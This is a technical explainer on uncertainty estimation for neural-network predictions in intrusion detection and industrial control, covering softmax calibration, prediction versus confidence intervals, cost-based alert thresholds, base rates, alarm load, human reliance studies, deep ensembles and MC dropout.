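# Uncertainty estimation for neural network predictions in safety-critical systems, with intrusion detection and industrial control as the main cases

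## Why a neural network's prediction needs an uncertainty estimate

Uncertainty estimation means reporting, with each prediction a model makes, a measure of how far to trust it. This measure may be a probability, a variance, an interval or a set of possible labels. The models discussed here are neural networks, functions with thousands or millions of weights that are adjusted during training so that the outputs match recorded examples. Operators now use them where a wrong output can stop a plant or let an intruder through. Two such settings are intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic or computers and raise alerts on suspected attacks, and industrial control systems, the sensors, controllers and networks that run a physical process such as a waterworks.

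A trained network returns an answer for any input of the right format. If its training data held normal traffic and five kinds of attack, it will assign one of those six labels even to a new kind of attack or to random bytes. The label looks the same whether it is a routine classification or a guess, so whoever acts on it needs some way to tell the difference.

### Three kinds of predictor and who acts on them

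A predictor, in what follows, is any trained model that outputs a class, a number or an anomaly score.

In intrusion detection, a neural network can classify network flows. A flow summarizes one connection between two machines, including its duration, the bytes sent each way, and the ports. The classifier labels each flow as benign or as a type of attack. Usually a security analyst reads the alerts, though some sites let software block the connection automatically. If the classifier confidently labels a real attack as benign, nobody investigates it. At a site with automatic blocking, the classifier can also cut an operator off from a pump by confidently labeling a legitimate command as an attack.

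An anomaly detector on plant sensors learns from examples of normal operation. Multaheb, Zimmering and Niggemann (2021), in *Expressing uncertainty in neural networks for production systems*, describe two designs. One network compresses the current sensor readings into a few numbers and reconstructs the readings from them; the other forecasts the next readings from the recent ones. In both, the anomaly score is the distance between the computed and the measured values. A fixed threshold on that distance works poorly because noise in a plant often grows with the signal, so an anomaly in a quiet operating mode can produce a much smaller distance than normal noise does in a noisy one. The detector therefore needs an estimate of how much scatter is normal at each moment. Multaheb and colleagues regard such an estimate as a precondition for using networks in closed control loops, where the output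 triggers an action without an expert interpreting it first.

A forecasting model outputs a number, such as the level of a tank in ten minutes or the days left before a bearing fails. A controller may open a valve based on the tank forecast, and a maintenance planner may order parts based on the bearing forecast. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives a fictional example of a model meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead. It identifies the risk that staff replace sound equipment too early. The opposite error, a confident forecast of long life for a failing machine, leads to an unplanned outage.

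CISA and its partner agencies warn that false alarms cause needless downtime and distract operators, who then make mistakes of their own. They also warn that operators who rely too heavily on a model will miss the dangers it misses. They advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. This is sensible, but the human adds little if every output looks equally certain.

Attackers are also changing the traffic that these predictors receive. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), the US National Security Agency and four other federal agencies warn of AI-generated exploitation scripts aimed at Siemens S7 controllers, the small industrial computers that switch pumps and valves. The scripts are disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, and the agencies list safety incidents and equipment damage among the possible results. AI assistance lets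 attackers revise their code quickly, so a classifier trained on last year's recordings will probably receive traffic that those recordings do not contain.

### Why a softmax score is not automatically a probability

Most classifiers already output something that looks like an uncertainty estimate. The last layer of the network computes one raw score z for each class, and a function named softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

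p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a neural network gives a traffic flow raw scores of 2 for "benign", 1 for "port scan" and 0 for "denial of service". Softmax turns these into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The 0.67 does not necessarily mean that the flow has a 67% chance of being benign.

There is some basis for reading the softmax output as a probability. Networks are normally trained to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises low scores on the correct class, and under that loss the output is an estimate of each class's probability given the input. But the softmax formula guarantees only that the numbers are positive and sum to one, which is also true of an untrained network. Whether 67% of the flows scored as 67% benign are in fact benign has to be tested on data, and modern networks are generally overconfident. The sum also covers only the classes in the training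 data, so when a new attack appears, the network divides the full 100% among labels that are all wrong.

*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a handwritten digit whose highest softmax score is 0.3. The low score could reflect a poorly supported prediction, or it could equally reflect a well-supported finding that 30% of digits of this shape belong to the class. Training also involves randomness, so a second run on the same data may produce different weights and a different score. One score from one network is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

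The problem gets worse far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, a common type that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores are linear functions of the input. As an input is multiplied by ever larger factors, it eventually stays in one region. The gap between the highest score and the rest then grows without limit, so the softmax probability of the highest-scoring class approaches 1. In the example above, scores ten times as large (20, 10 and 0) would give "benign" a probability of 0.99995. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in that region.

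Dividing all the scores by a constant does not fix this overconfidence, and neither does rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold, since confidence is high far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a different kind of network, which scores an input by its distance from stored training points, gives nearly equal confidence to all classes when the input is far from all of those points. So the overconfidence comes from the design of ReLU networks and is not inevitable in a classifier. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class whose score exceeds those of the original classes far from the training data.

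The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values and level transmitter readings have fixed ranges, but the byte counts and durations of network flows have no natural upper limit. Flow classifiers therefore come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, unless preprocessing clips extreme values.

Warnings against relying on softmax confidence are common, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reprints a list of them. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give reasons for a milder view. They measured how well softmax confidence separates familiar images from images of an unrelated kind, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50%. Softmax confidence scored from 75% to 99% across datasets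 and network designs, and methods built for the purpose typically added only 1 to 5 points. They argue that this is because a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes. An unrelated image has few of those features, or has them in odd combinations, so it tends to produce weak scores that lie close together.

When softmax confidence failed in these tests, the failures came more from overlap than from the kind of extrapolation in the theorem. In its last layer, the network represented unfamiliar images in the same region as familiar ones. This is a concern for intrusion detection because an attacker may try to create such overlap, for example with a script that imitates a monitoring tool, whereas Pearce and colleagues studied images that nobody had chosen to deceive the network. Softmax confidence is a reasonable baseline that any method that needs more computation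 should have to beat, but it is weak evidence for a safety claim.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not remove it. When a pump fills a tank, the surface sloshes and the level sensor's readings scatter by a couple of centimetres, however many months of past readings the engineer has. In network traffic, a short encrypted connection that ends in a failed login may come from an employee's typing error or an attacker's first guess at a password, and the two flows can have the same duration and byte counts.

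*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned, and more relevant data would reduce it. If the tank's level stayed between two and four metres throughout the training period and staff then drain it to thirty centimetres for an inspection, the forecaster has no basis for its output. A flow classifier trained on a million examples of web browsing and forty of a rare attack has little more basis for its output when that attack occurs.

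The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what data is recorded. A log of earlier login attempts from the same address would resolve many of the ambiguous logins, showing that the apparently irreducible noise came from a missing input. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. An engineer can respond to epistemic uncertainty by collecting and labeling more data, or by sending the case to a person. Aleatoric uncertainty requires a better sensor, an additional measurement or a wider alarm margin. A softmax layer can capture the aleatoric uncertainty that arises where classes overlap, but it cannot reliably represent epistemic uncertainty. Methods that compare several networks can estimate each separately.

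### Calibration, coverage and distribution shift

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives a 90% chance on a hundred occasions that a tank will pass its high mark within the hour, the level should pass the mark on about ninety of them. If a calibrated classifier gives each of a thousand network flows a 0.8 probability of being an attack, about eight hundred should be attacks. Calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. Where 1% of flows are attacks, a classifier that outputs 0.01 for every flow is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish attacks from normal traffic.

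The corresponding idea for intervals and sets is *coverage*, the share of cases in which they contain the true value. Intervals with 95% coverage for a tank level contain the measured level at about 950 of 1,000 time steps. A classifier can output a set of labels, such as "benign or port scan", and at 95% coverage the set contains the true label for 95% of flows. Coverage can be raised just by widening the intervals, so *PIVEN* (2020) pairs the coverage rate with the average width. *Calibrated Prediction Intervals for Neural Network Regressors* (2018) starts from the observation that an interval holding 95% of the network's own probability need not contain the true value 95% of the time.

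Coverage is also an average, so it can hide poor performance under particular conditions. Suppose a tank's level is steady 90% of the time and the tank is filling the other 10%. If the prediction intervals contain the true level in 99% of steady moments but only 60% of filling moments, overall coverage is 95.1%. The intervals meet a 95% target even though they often miss the true level during filling, the only operation in which the tank could overflow.

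All these figures come from past data, and they carry over only if new data resemble it. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. For example, deposits may make a level sensor read three centimetres high after a year, or night-time traffic may triple when a company moves its backups to a cloud service. CISA and its partners list this kind of drift, including drift from altered production processes, among the causes of reduced safety and availability. An *out-of-distribution input* is a single case unlike the training data, such as a level reading taken through foam when no foam formed during the training period, or a flow from an attack type that did not exist then. Such an input can appear in an otherwise unchanged stream, and a slow shift can spoil a model's calibration without any single input looking strange.

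### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A *confidence interval* is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as an average or a model parameter. A *prediction interval* looks similar on a chart, but it is a range for the next measured value.

Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021), in *Coverage Intervals*, compute both from the same sixteen measurements of the iron content of an ore powder. The measurements average 67.10%, with a standard deviation s of 0.47. With m = 16, the two 95% intervals are:

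- confidence interval for the average: 67.10 ± 2.131 × s/√m, or 66.85 to 67.35
- prediction interval for one further unit: 67.10 ± 2.131 × s × √(1 + 1/m), or 66.07 to 68.14

The factor 2.131 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the small sample. The prediction interval is about four times as wide as the confidence interval. It contains fifteen of the sixteen measurements, while the confidence interval contains only seven. Both results are acceptable because the confidence interval estimates the mean, not the range of individual measurements.

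ASTM, the standards organisation, explains the difference between a confidence interval and a prediction interval in a note for engineers. The error in predicting a new observation combines the scatter of the observation itself, with variance σ², and the error in the estimated average, with variance σ²/n. More data shrinks only the second part. For 10,000 independent readings of a steady tank level with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about ±0.04 cm, and the 95% prediction interval for the next reading is about ±3.9 cm. An anomaly detector that used the confidence interval as its alarm band would raise an alarm on about 98% of normal readings.

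Some published papers confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals. *A comparison between behavioral similarity methods vs standard deviation method* (2025), a paper on financial forecasting, defines a prediction interval correctly in words but computes it with SD/√N, the formula for the standard error of an average, which makes it far too narrow. Multaheb and colleagues make a harmless naming error. They judge new sensor samples against a band of two standard deviations, which is the right kind of band, but call it a "confidence interval".

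Confidence intervals are easy to mistake for prediction intervals with neural networks, because several popular methods measure how much the prediction varies when the network is retrained. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) explains that a confidence interval covers the true function value, without noise, and reflects only epistemic uncertainty, while a prediction interval covers a new observation and so includes aleatoric uncertainty as well. *GeoConformal prediction* (2024) makes the same point about bootstrapping, in which a model is refitted to resampled data. The spread of the average predictions gives a confidence interval because it leaves out the residual noise. An assessor who is unsure which kind of interval a supplier has delivered can check what percentage of new readings fall inside a "95%" band. If only 40% do, a mislabelled confidence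 interval is one of the first things to suspect.

### The order of the work

The engineer first decides which action the estimate has to support and considers the consequences of each kind of error, then chooses a method that produces the estimate. The engineer then corrects the estimate using labelled data kept out of training and tests it on further data. Once deployed, the system needs a set response to uncertain cases, such as passing them to a person. The engineer also has to keep the estimate accurate as sensors drift, traffic changes and attackers adapt. Finally, an assessor judges whether the safety claim built on the estimate follows from the evidence.

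## Deciding what the estimate must support: costs, base rates and responses

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it can change what a person or controller does. Different responses require different kinds of estimate, and some leave less than a second to compute one.

### Responses to an uncertain prediction

The table lists five common responses. A *novelty signal* is a score for how much an input differs from the training data, and a *set-point* is the value a controller tries to maintain, such as a pump speed. The times are rough and depend on the process.

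| Response | Estimate it needs | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts in a queue | Any score that puts likelier attacks higher | Seconds to minutes |
| Pass the case to an analyst | Calibrated probability, plus a novelty signal for unfamiliar inputs | Seconds, after which the analyst needs minutes or longer |
| Hold the last safe set-point | Novelty signal, or the width of a prediction interval | Within one control cycle, often under a second |
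| Switch to a simpler verified controller | Novelty signal, or the width of a prediction interval | Within one control cycle, or before a hold expires |
| Widen an operating margin | Prediction interval | Before the process can reach its limit |

Ranking alerts is the use least affected by errors in the probabilities. If every probability in the queue is ten times too high, the order stays the same and the analyst still starts with the alert most likely to be an attack.

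Passing a case to a person is a form of *abstention*, in which the system declines to act on a prediction. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues tested abstention on CICIDS18, a public dataset of network traffic with labelled attacks. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) got 12.3% of cases wrong. Withholding 24% of its outputs cut the errors to 2.25%, but only 41% of the withheld outputs were errors. At a site with a million flows a day, the same rule would send about 240,000 flows a day to analysts. No team can read that many, so most would need an automatic response.

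Abstention worked far better on MetroPT, a dataset of air and oil leaks in a control system, where another tree-based classifier's errors fell from 12.6% to 0.13% and over 99% of the withheld outputs were errors. Zoppi and colleagues had removed the oil leaks from the training data, and a separate check on the inputs caught nearly all the resulting mistakes. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 was the worst rule overall. It withheld 62% of one classifier's outputs on the network data and almost none of some others'. Engineers can compare such rules by plotting error against the share of outputs withheld, which gives the accuracy-rejection curve.

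What happens after an abstention depends on the sector. As Zoppi and colleagues point out, a car can brake and a railway system can stop a component that stops producing output, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Many plants are in between, since they can shut down, but doing so is expensive and can carry its own risks.

Holding the last safe set-point gains limited time. Suppose a neural network chooses the speed of a filling pump, and the system freezes that speed when an unfamiliar reading arrives. If the level is 30 cm below the overflow and rising by one centimetre a minute, the hold is safe for less than half an hour. The hold therefore needs a time limit and a further response for when it expires, such as a plain controller that stops the pump at a fixed level. The system also needs two uncertainty thresholds, a high one for taking control from the network and a lower one for returning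 it. With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth whenever the uncertainty stays close to it.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises the arrangements suggested by ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems. One is a non-AI backup, which may be another controller or a harmless "null action". A designer can also restrict the model to a safe range of actions, or run several models and combine their outputs by vote.

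The system from Flehmig and colleagues forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread while a ship takes on fuel. A group of small neural networks estimates the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A statistical model then takes seconds to forecast the concentration with an interval, whereas fluid-dynamics simulations take hours. When the interval is wide, Flehmig and colleagues want operators to widen the safety margin by triggering a safety measure early rather than waiting. An independent emergency shutdown still acts when the measured concentration reaches the flammable limit, whatever the forecast. The shutdown needs to be independent because the networks severely underestimated the largest leaks. The statistical model takes the estimated leak rate as its input, so in the most dangerous cases its whole interval can be too low.

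### Setting the alert threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a flow is an attack. Take the cost of a false alarm as 1 and the cost of a missed attack as r. An alert has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is wasted if the flow is benign. Staying silent has an expected cost of r × p. The alert is the cheaper choice when

r × p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(1 + r)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.091. At r = 1,000 it is about 0.001. The usual software default of 0.5 corresponds to r = 1, so a site that keeps it treats a missed intrusion as no worse than a false alarm. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) used a ratio of 4, giving security analysts four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email. Under that scheme, an analyst should report any email with more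 than a 20% chance of being malicious.

The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two public image detectors on the same test photographs. At a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other 8.4%.

Often nobody can agree on how much weight to give a miss, especially where people could die. The site can then choose a tolerable miss rate and set the threshold from labelled examples kept out of training. For a 5% target, Sandireddy's thresholds were 0.277 for one fire and smoke detector and 0.420 for the other. False alarms occurred on 1.2–3.0% of images without fire or smoke, depending on how the boxes in an image were combined into one score. With a 1% target, the range rose to 6.7–21.9%. The target also held only on average: both detectors missed more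 than 8% of the images that showed smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire.

A third option, human review, changes the calculation. Suppose a review costs 0.2 of a false alarm and the analyst is always right. With r = 10, review is cheaper than silence above p = 0.02 and cheaper than an immediate alert below p = 0.8. That is a wide band, but real analysts make mistakes. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, experienced analysts under time pressure typically detect 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. With the midpoints of those ranges, the expected cost of a review is

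0.2 + (10 × 0.125 × p) + 0.25 × (1 − p) = 0.45 + p

Review then has the lowest expected cost only between p = 0.05 and p = 0.275. Below that range the system should not raise an alert, and above it the system should act at once, for example by blocking the connection. An engineer who assumes perfect reviewers will therefore send them many cases that an automatic response would handle at a lower expected cost.

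### Base rates and the meaning of a score

The right value of p depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common attacks are in actual operation. Take a network with one million flows a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of benign flows. Each day it produces

- 100 × 0.99 = 99 true alerts
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alerts

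Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. Better detection would hardly raise that share, because catching every attack would add only one true alert a day, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) introduced this argument to the field. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that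 catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) distinguishes the share of normal readings that a detector flags from the share of flagged readings that are false alarms. It interprets the second as the fraction of investigation effort wasted. In the example of a million flows, the first is 1% and the second is 99%. A supplier who reports only the 1% omits the figure that determines the analysts' workload.

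The base rate also changes what an individual score means. Developers often test detectors on data in which half the flows are attacks, because a realistic sample would contain too few. Suppose a detector is well calibrated on such data and gives a flow a score of 0.9. The correction is easiest with odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

odds in operation = odds from the score × (odds of an attack in operation ÷ odds of an attack in the test data)

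A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Half the flows in the test data are attacks, so the odds of an attack there are 1 to 1. In operation, one flow in 10,000 is an attack, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. Correcting the score for this difference gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.0009 that the flow is an attack.

With r = 10, the site should alert at a true probability of 0.091, which corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.999. Alerting at an uncorrected score of 0.9 makes sense only if a miss is more than about 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. Some sites may well judge a miss to be that bad, but they should choose that ratio deliberately.

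The correction assumes that attacks and benign flows each look the same in the test data as in operation, and that only their proportions differ. It also depends heavily on the highest scores, where a developer needs thousands of test flows to tell 0.999 from 0.9999. The base rate also changes, since one port scan can add thousands of hostile flows within minutes. Ranking flows by score avoids most of these problems because the correction doesn't change their order.

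How to respond when most alerts are false is a question of policy as well as statistics. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

### From a false-alarm rate to an operator's workload

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.001 produces about 86 false alarms a day on a sensor that delivers a reading every second (86,400 × 0.001).

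Industry has limits to compare this with. ISA-18.2, the alarm-management standard of the International Society of Automation, uses the number of alarms that reach one operator. According to Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, about 150 a day (one every ten minutes) is likely to be acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. EEMUA 191, a widely used engineering guide, sets a matching limit for steady operation, an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes, and also calls for fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The guide has since reached a fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), which anyone starting a new project should consult.

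One detector with 86 false alarms a day thus uses up more than half of the acceptable load with false alarms alone. Four such detectors exceed the maximum. The alarms' priority matters too. Emerson, a control system supplier, lists a target of about 5% for the share of high-priority alarms, which would be seven or eight of the 150.

The engineer can work backwards from such a budget. If 100 sensors, each read once a second, may produce ten false alarms a day in total, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 1.2 per million readings. That allows each sensor one false alarm every ten days, so the engineer needs at least ten days of normal readings to support the threshold, and more in practice because successive readings resemble each other.

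That resemblance also makes false alarms arrive in clusters. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, which is within the acceptable limit, but included one burst of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. The operators probably missed about 180 of the alarms in those two bursts. An *alarm flood* is a rate of alarms greater than the operator can effectively manage, and IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. A detector that is uncertain about an unfamiliar operating state will tend to raise its alarms in similar bursts during a start-up or an upset, when the operator is busiest.

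Some of the load comes from alarms that switch on and off repeatedly as a value hovers near its threshold. These made up 52% of all alarms across 15 power-plant projects that Hollifield's employer reviewed. A short delay or a gap between the on and off thresholds usually stops this. But a 30-second delay also delays every real alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* requires that an alarm leave the operator enough time to respond before the plant's condition escalates.

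*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, calls for extra documentation, training and testing for alarms when a site relies on an operator's response to them to prevent a major accident. If the site claims that the alarm and the response together reduce the risk by a factor of more than ten, HSE classes them as a safety instrumented system, and the standards for such systems apply. A neural network that raises such an alarm would become part of that claim.

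Too many false alarms also change how people treat real ones. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of plant control suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false.

### How people use uncertain predictions

Deferring a case to a person helps only if the person decides it better than the system would. Recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether people do, and few directly test a per-case uncertainty estimate.

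Bono, at Microsoft, ran the largest of these trials, with 167 professional security analysts and an AI agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. A control group worked through 25 emails in random order. A second group's queue started with the emails that the agent judged malicious, with no mention of AI. A third group had the same order and also saw the agent's verdicts, its reasons and its accuracy, which was 80% for "malicious" verdicts and 95% for "not malicious" verdicts. Bono planted one false alarm and one missed attack in each queue.

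If analysts read only the emails that the agent judged malicious, they found between 3.1 and 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. The lower figure assumes a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and the rest from the displayed verdicts and reasons. This favours ranking and filtering, which also need the least from an uncertainty estimate.

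The accuracy figures did not prevent analysts from repeating the agent's misses. When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict also missed the attack, against 17% of the control group. The groups did not differ significantly on the agent's false alarms. Bono concludes that analysts add little by checking emails the agent has cleared, so the product should close those cases automatically. But the control group caught 83% of the same attacks, so a site could instead send analysts a sample of the cleared emails without the verdict, as an independent check.

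People can also gain too little from a good model. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants scored 37.0% unaided on a difficult task. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they scored only 49.8% after seeing its answers and 48.8% with explanations. If the AI had been as accurate as usual, participants would have scored much higher by accepting every answer.

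In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 24 people, half security analysts and half graduate students, sorted simulated alerts using four kinds of display. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display alone, 71% with a short written reason and 82% with both. Many participants only glanced at the confidence display. The study is small, with four alerts per person for each display, and it didn't test people without any aid. It therefore shows that the confidence display did worse than the alternatives, but not whether it helped or hurt compared with no aid.

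Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover. It recovered faster in the two simpler scenarios than a group with the same screens but no AI. In the hardest scenario, an overheating reactor with an alarm flood, the AI did not significantly improve the outcome. A comparison of two other groups showed that filtering out the less important alarms did reduce errors in that scenario. With about twenty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI, but it does not support a design that relies on AI advice when the operator is overloaded.

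Some kinds of estimate have hardly been tested with people. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making (2025)* argues that researchers still lack a deep understanding of how people use prediction sets, such as "benign or port scan", to make decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage (2026)* tests a confidence display for security alerts only in simulation and leaves a planned trial with 40 people to future work. A supplier who cites such a simulation has not shown that the display helps analysts make better decisions.

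A site can use Bono's method to collect its own evidence. It can plant known attacks and known harmless cases in the analysts' queue, show the uncertainty estimate to only some analysts, and compare the two groups' decisions. The planted cases should include some that the model gets wrong with high confidence, because analysts have the least reason to question those.

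## Estimating uncertainty with ensembles and dropout

A softmax score from one network cannot show whether the network has learned enough to classify an input reliably. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo (MC) dropout both produce several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. MC dropout uses only one network and switches off a different random selection of its units on each run. Both leave ordinary training almost unchanged, so engineers often try them before more elaborate methods.

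### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the procedure that most later work follows:

1. Choose a network design and a number of members, M. Their default is five.
2. Start each member from different random weights and train it on the whole training set, in its own random order. The members do not interact, so they can train in parallel.
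3. Use a *proper scoring rule* as the training loss, which means a loss whose average is lowest when the network reports the true probabilities. Cross-entropy already qualifies.
4. Run every member on each new input and combine the outputs. For a classifier, this means averaging the members' probabilities.

A forecaster needs a different loss from the usual squared error, which ignores noise. Each network outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

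½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the measured value. Suppose a forecast of a tank level is wrong by 6 cm. With all values in metres, the loss is −1.51 if the network gave σ = 0.03, −2.31 if it gave 0.06 and −1.18 if it gave 0.30. The loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the error, so training penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution.

Random starting weights and random ordering of the training data made the ensemble members different enough. Resampling the data for each member, a common practice with decision trees, made the results worse, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct records.

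The variance of the combined forecast is the sum of two averages over the members:

σ\*² = average of σ_m² + average of (μ_m − μ\*)²

Here μ_m and σ_m² are the mean and variance from member m, and μ\* is the average of the means. The first part is the noise that the members predict, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is how much their means differ, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

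Take three members that predict a level of 2.00, 2.02 and 2.10 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.03 m:

- combined mean: (2.00 + 2.02 + 2.10) / 3 = 2.04 m
- expected noise: 0.03² = 0.00090
- disagreement: (0.04² + 0.02² + 0.06²) / 3 = 0.00187
- combined standard deviation: √(0.00090 + 0.00187) ≈ 0.053 m

About two-thirds of this variance comes from disagreement among the ensemble members, so more data from similar conditions would probably help more than a better sensor. But three members give only a rough estimate of that disagreement. If the engineer divides by M − 1 instead of M, as statisticians do for small samples, the combined standard deviation rises to 0.061 m.

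A common shortcut is to train the ensemble members on squared error and report only the spread of their predictions, which would be 0.043 m here. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this works less well than learning the variance. The spread also leaves out sensor noise, so it gives a confidence interval, but an alarm band needs a prediction interval.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few members of an ensemble. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%.

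Ensemble members trained on the same data can make the same mistake. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used letters to test an ensemble trained only on handwritten digits, the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. The members of an intrusion detection ensemble could similarly agree that a disguised attack script is harmless.

### Splitting a classifier's uncertainty

For a classifier, the usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes. With two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class has a probability of 1, to 1 bit, when both have 0.5. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives the standard way to divide it:

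entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy of the members' predictions estimates the aleatoric part. The remainder, called the *mutual information*, measures disagreement between members, so it estimates the epistemic part. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

The table compares two ensembles that both give a network flow an average attack probability of 0.5.

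| | All members give 0.5 | Half give 0.99, half give 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

An analyst who sees only the average cannot distinguish these cases, but they call for different responses. The flow on which all members give 0.5 may be like the ambiguous failed login described earlier, which needs another measurement. The flow on which the members disagree is a good candidate for labelling. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) uses a distinction of this kind to find the most informative examples to learn from.

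The split describes the members' predictions, which may all be wrong. If every member gives a new attack a 0.99 probability of being benign, the total entropy is only 0.08 bits and the mutual information is zero, so the ensemble appears certain in both senses.

### MC dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each step it sets a random share of the units to zero, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

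1. Train one network with dropout before every layer of weights.
2. Run each new input through the network T times, with a fresh random selection of units each time.
3. Take the average of the T outputs as the prediction.
4. For a forecaster, take the variance of the T outputs and add a noise term, τ⁻¹.

They used 1,000 passes to draw their charts but got a reasonable estimate from 10. For a classifier, the entropy splits the same way as for an ensemble, with dropout passes in place of ensemble members.

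The noise term is easy to forget, and without it the result is again a confidence interval. The original method also uses the same noise term for every input. If a plant's noise grows with the signal, the network must output a variance for each input, as the members of a deep ensemble do.

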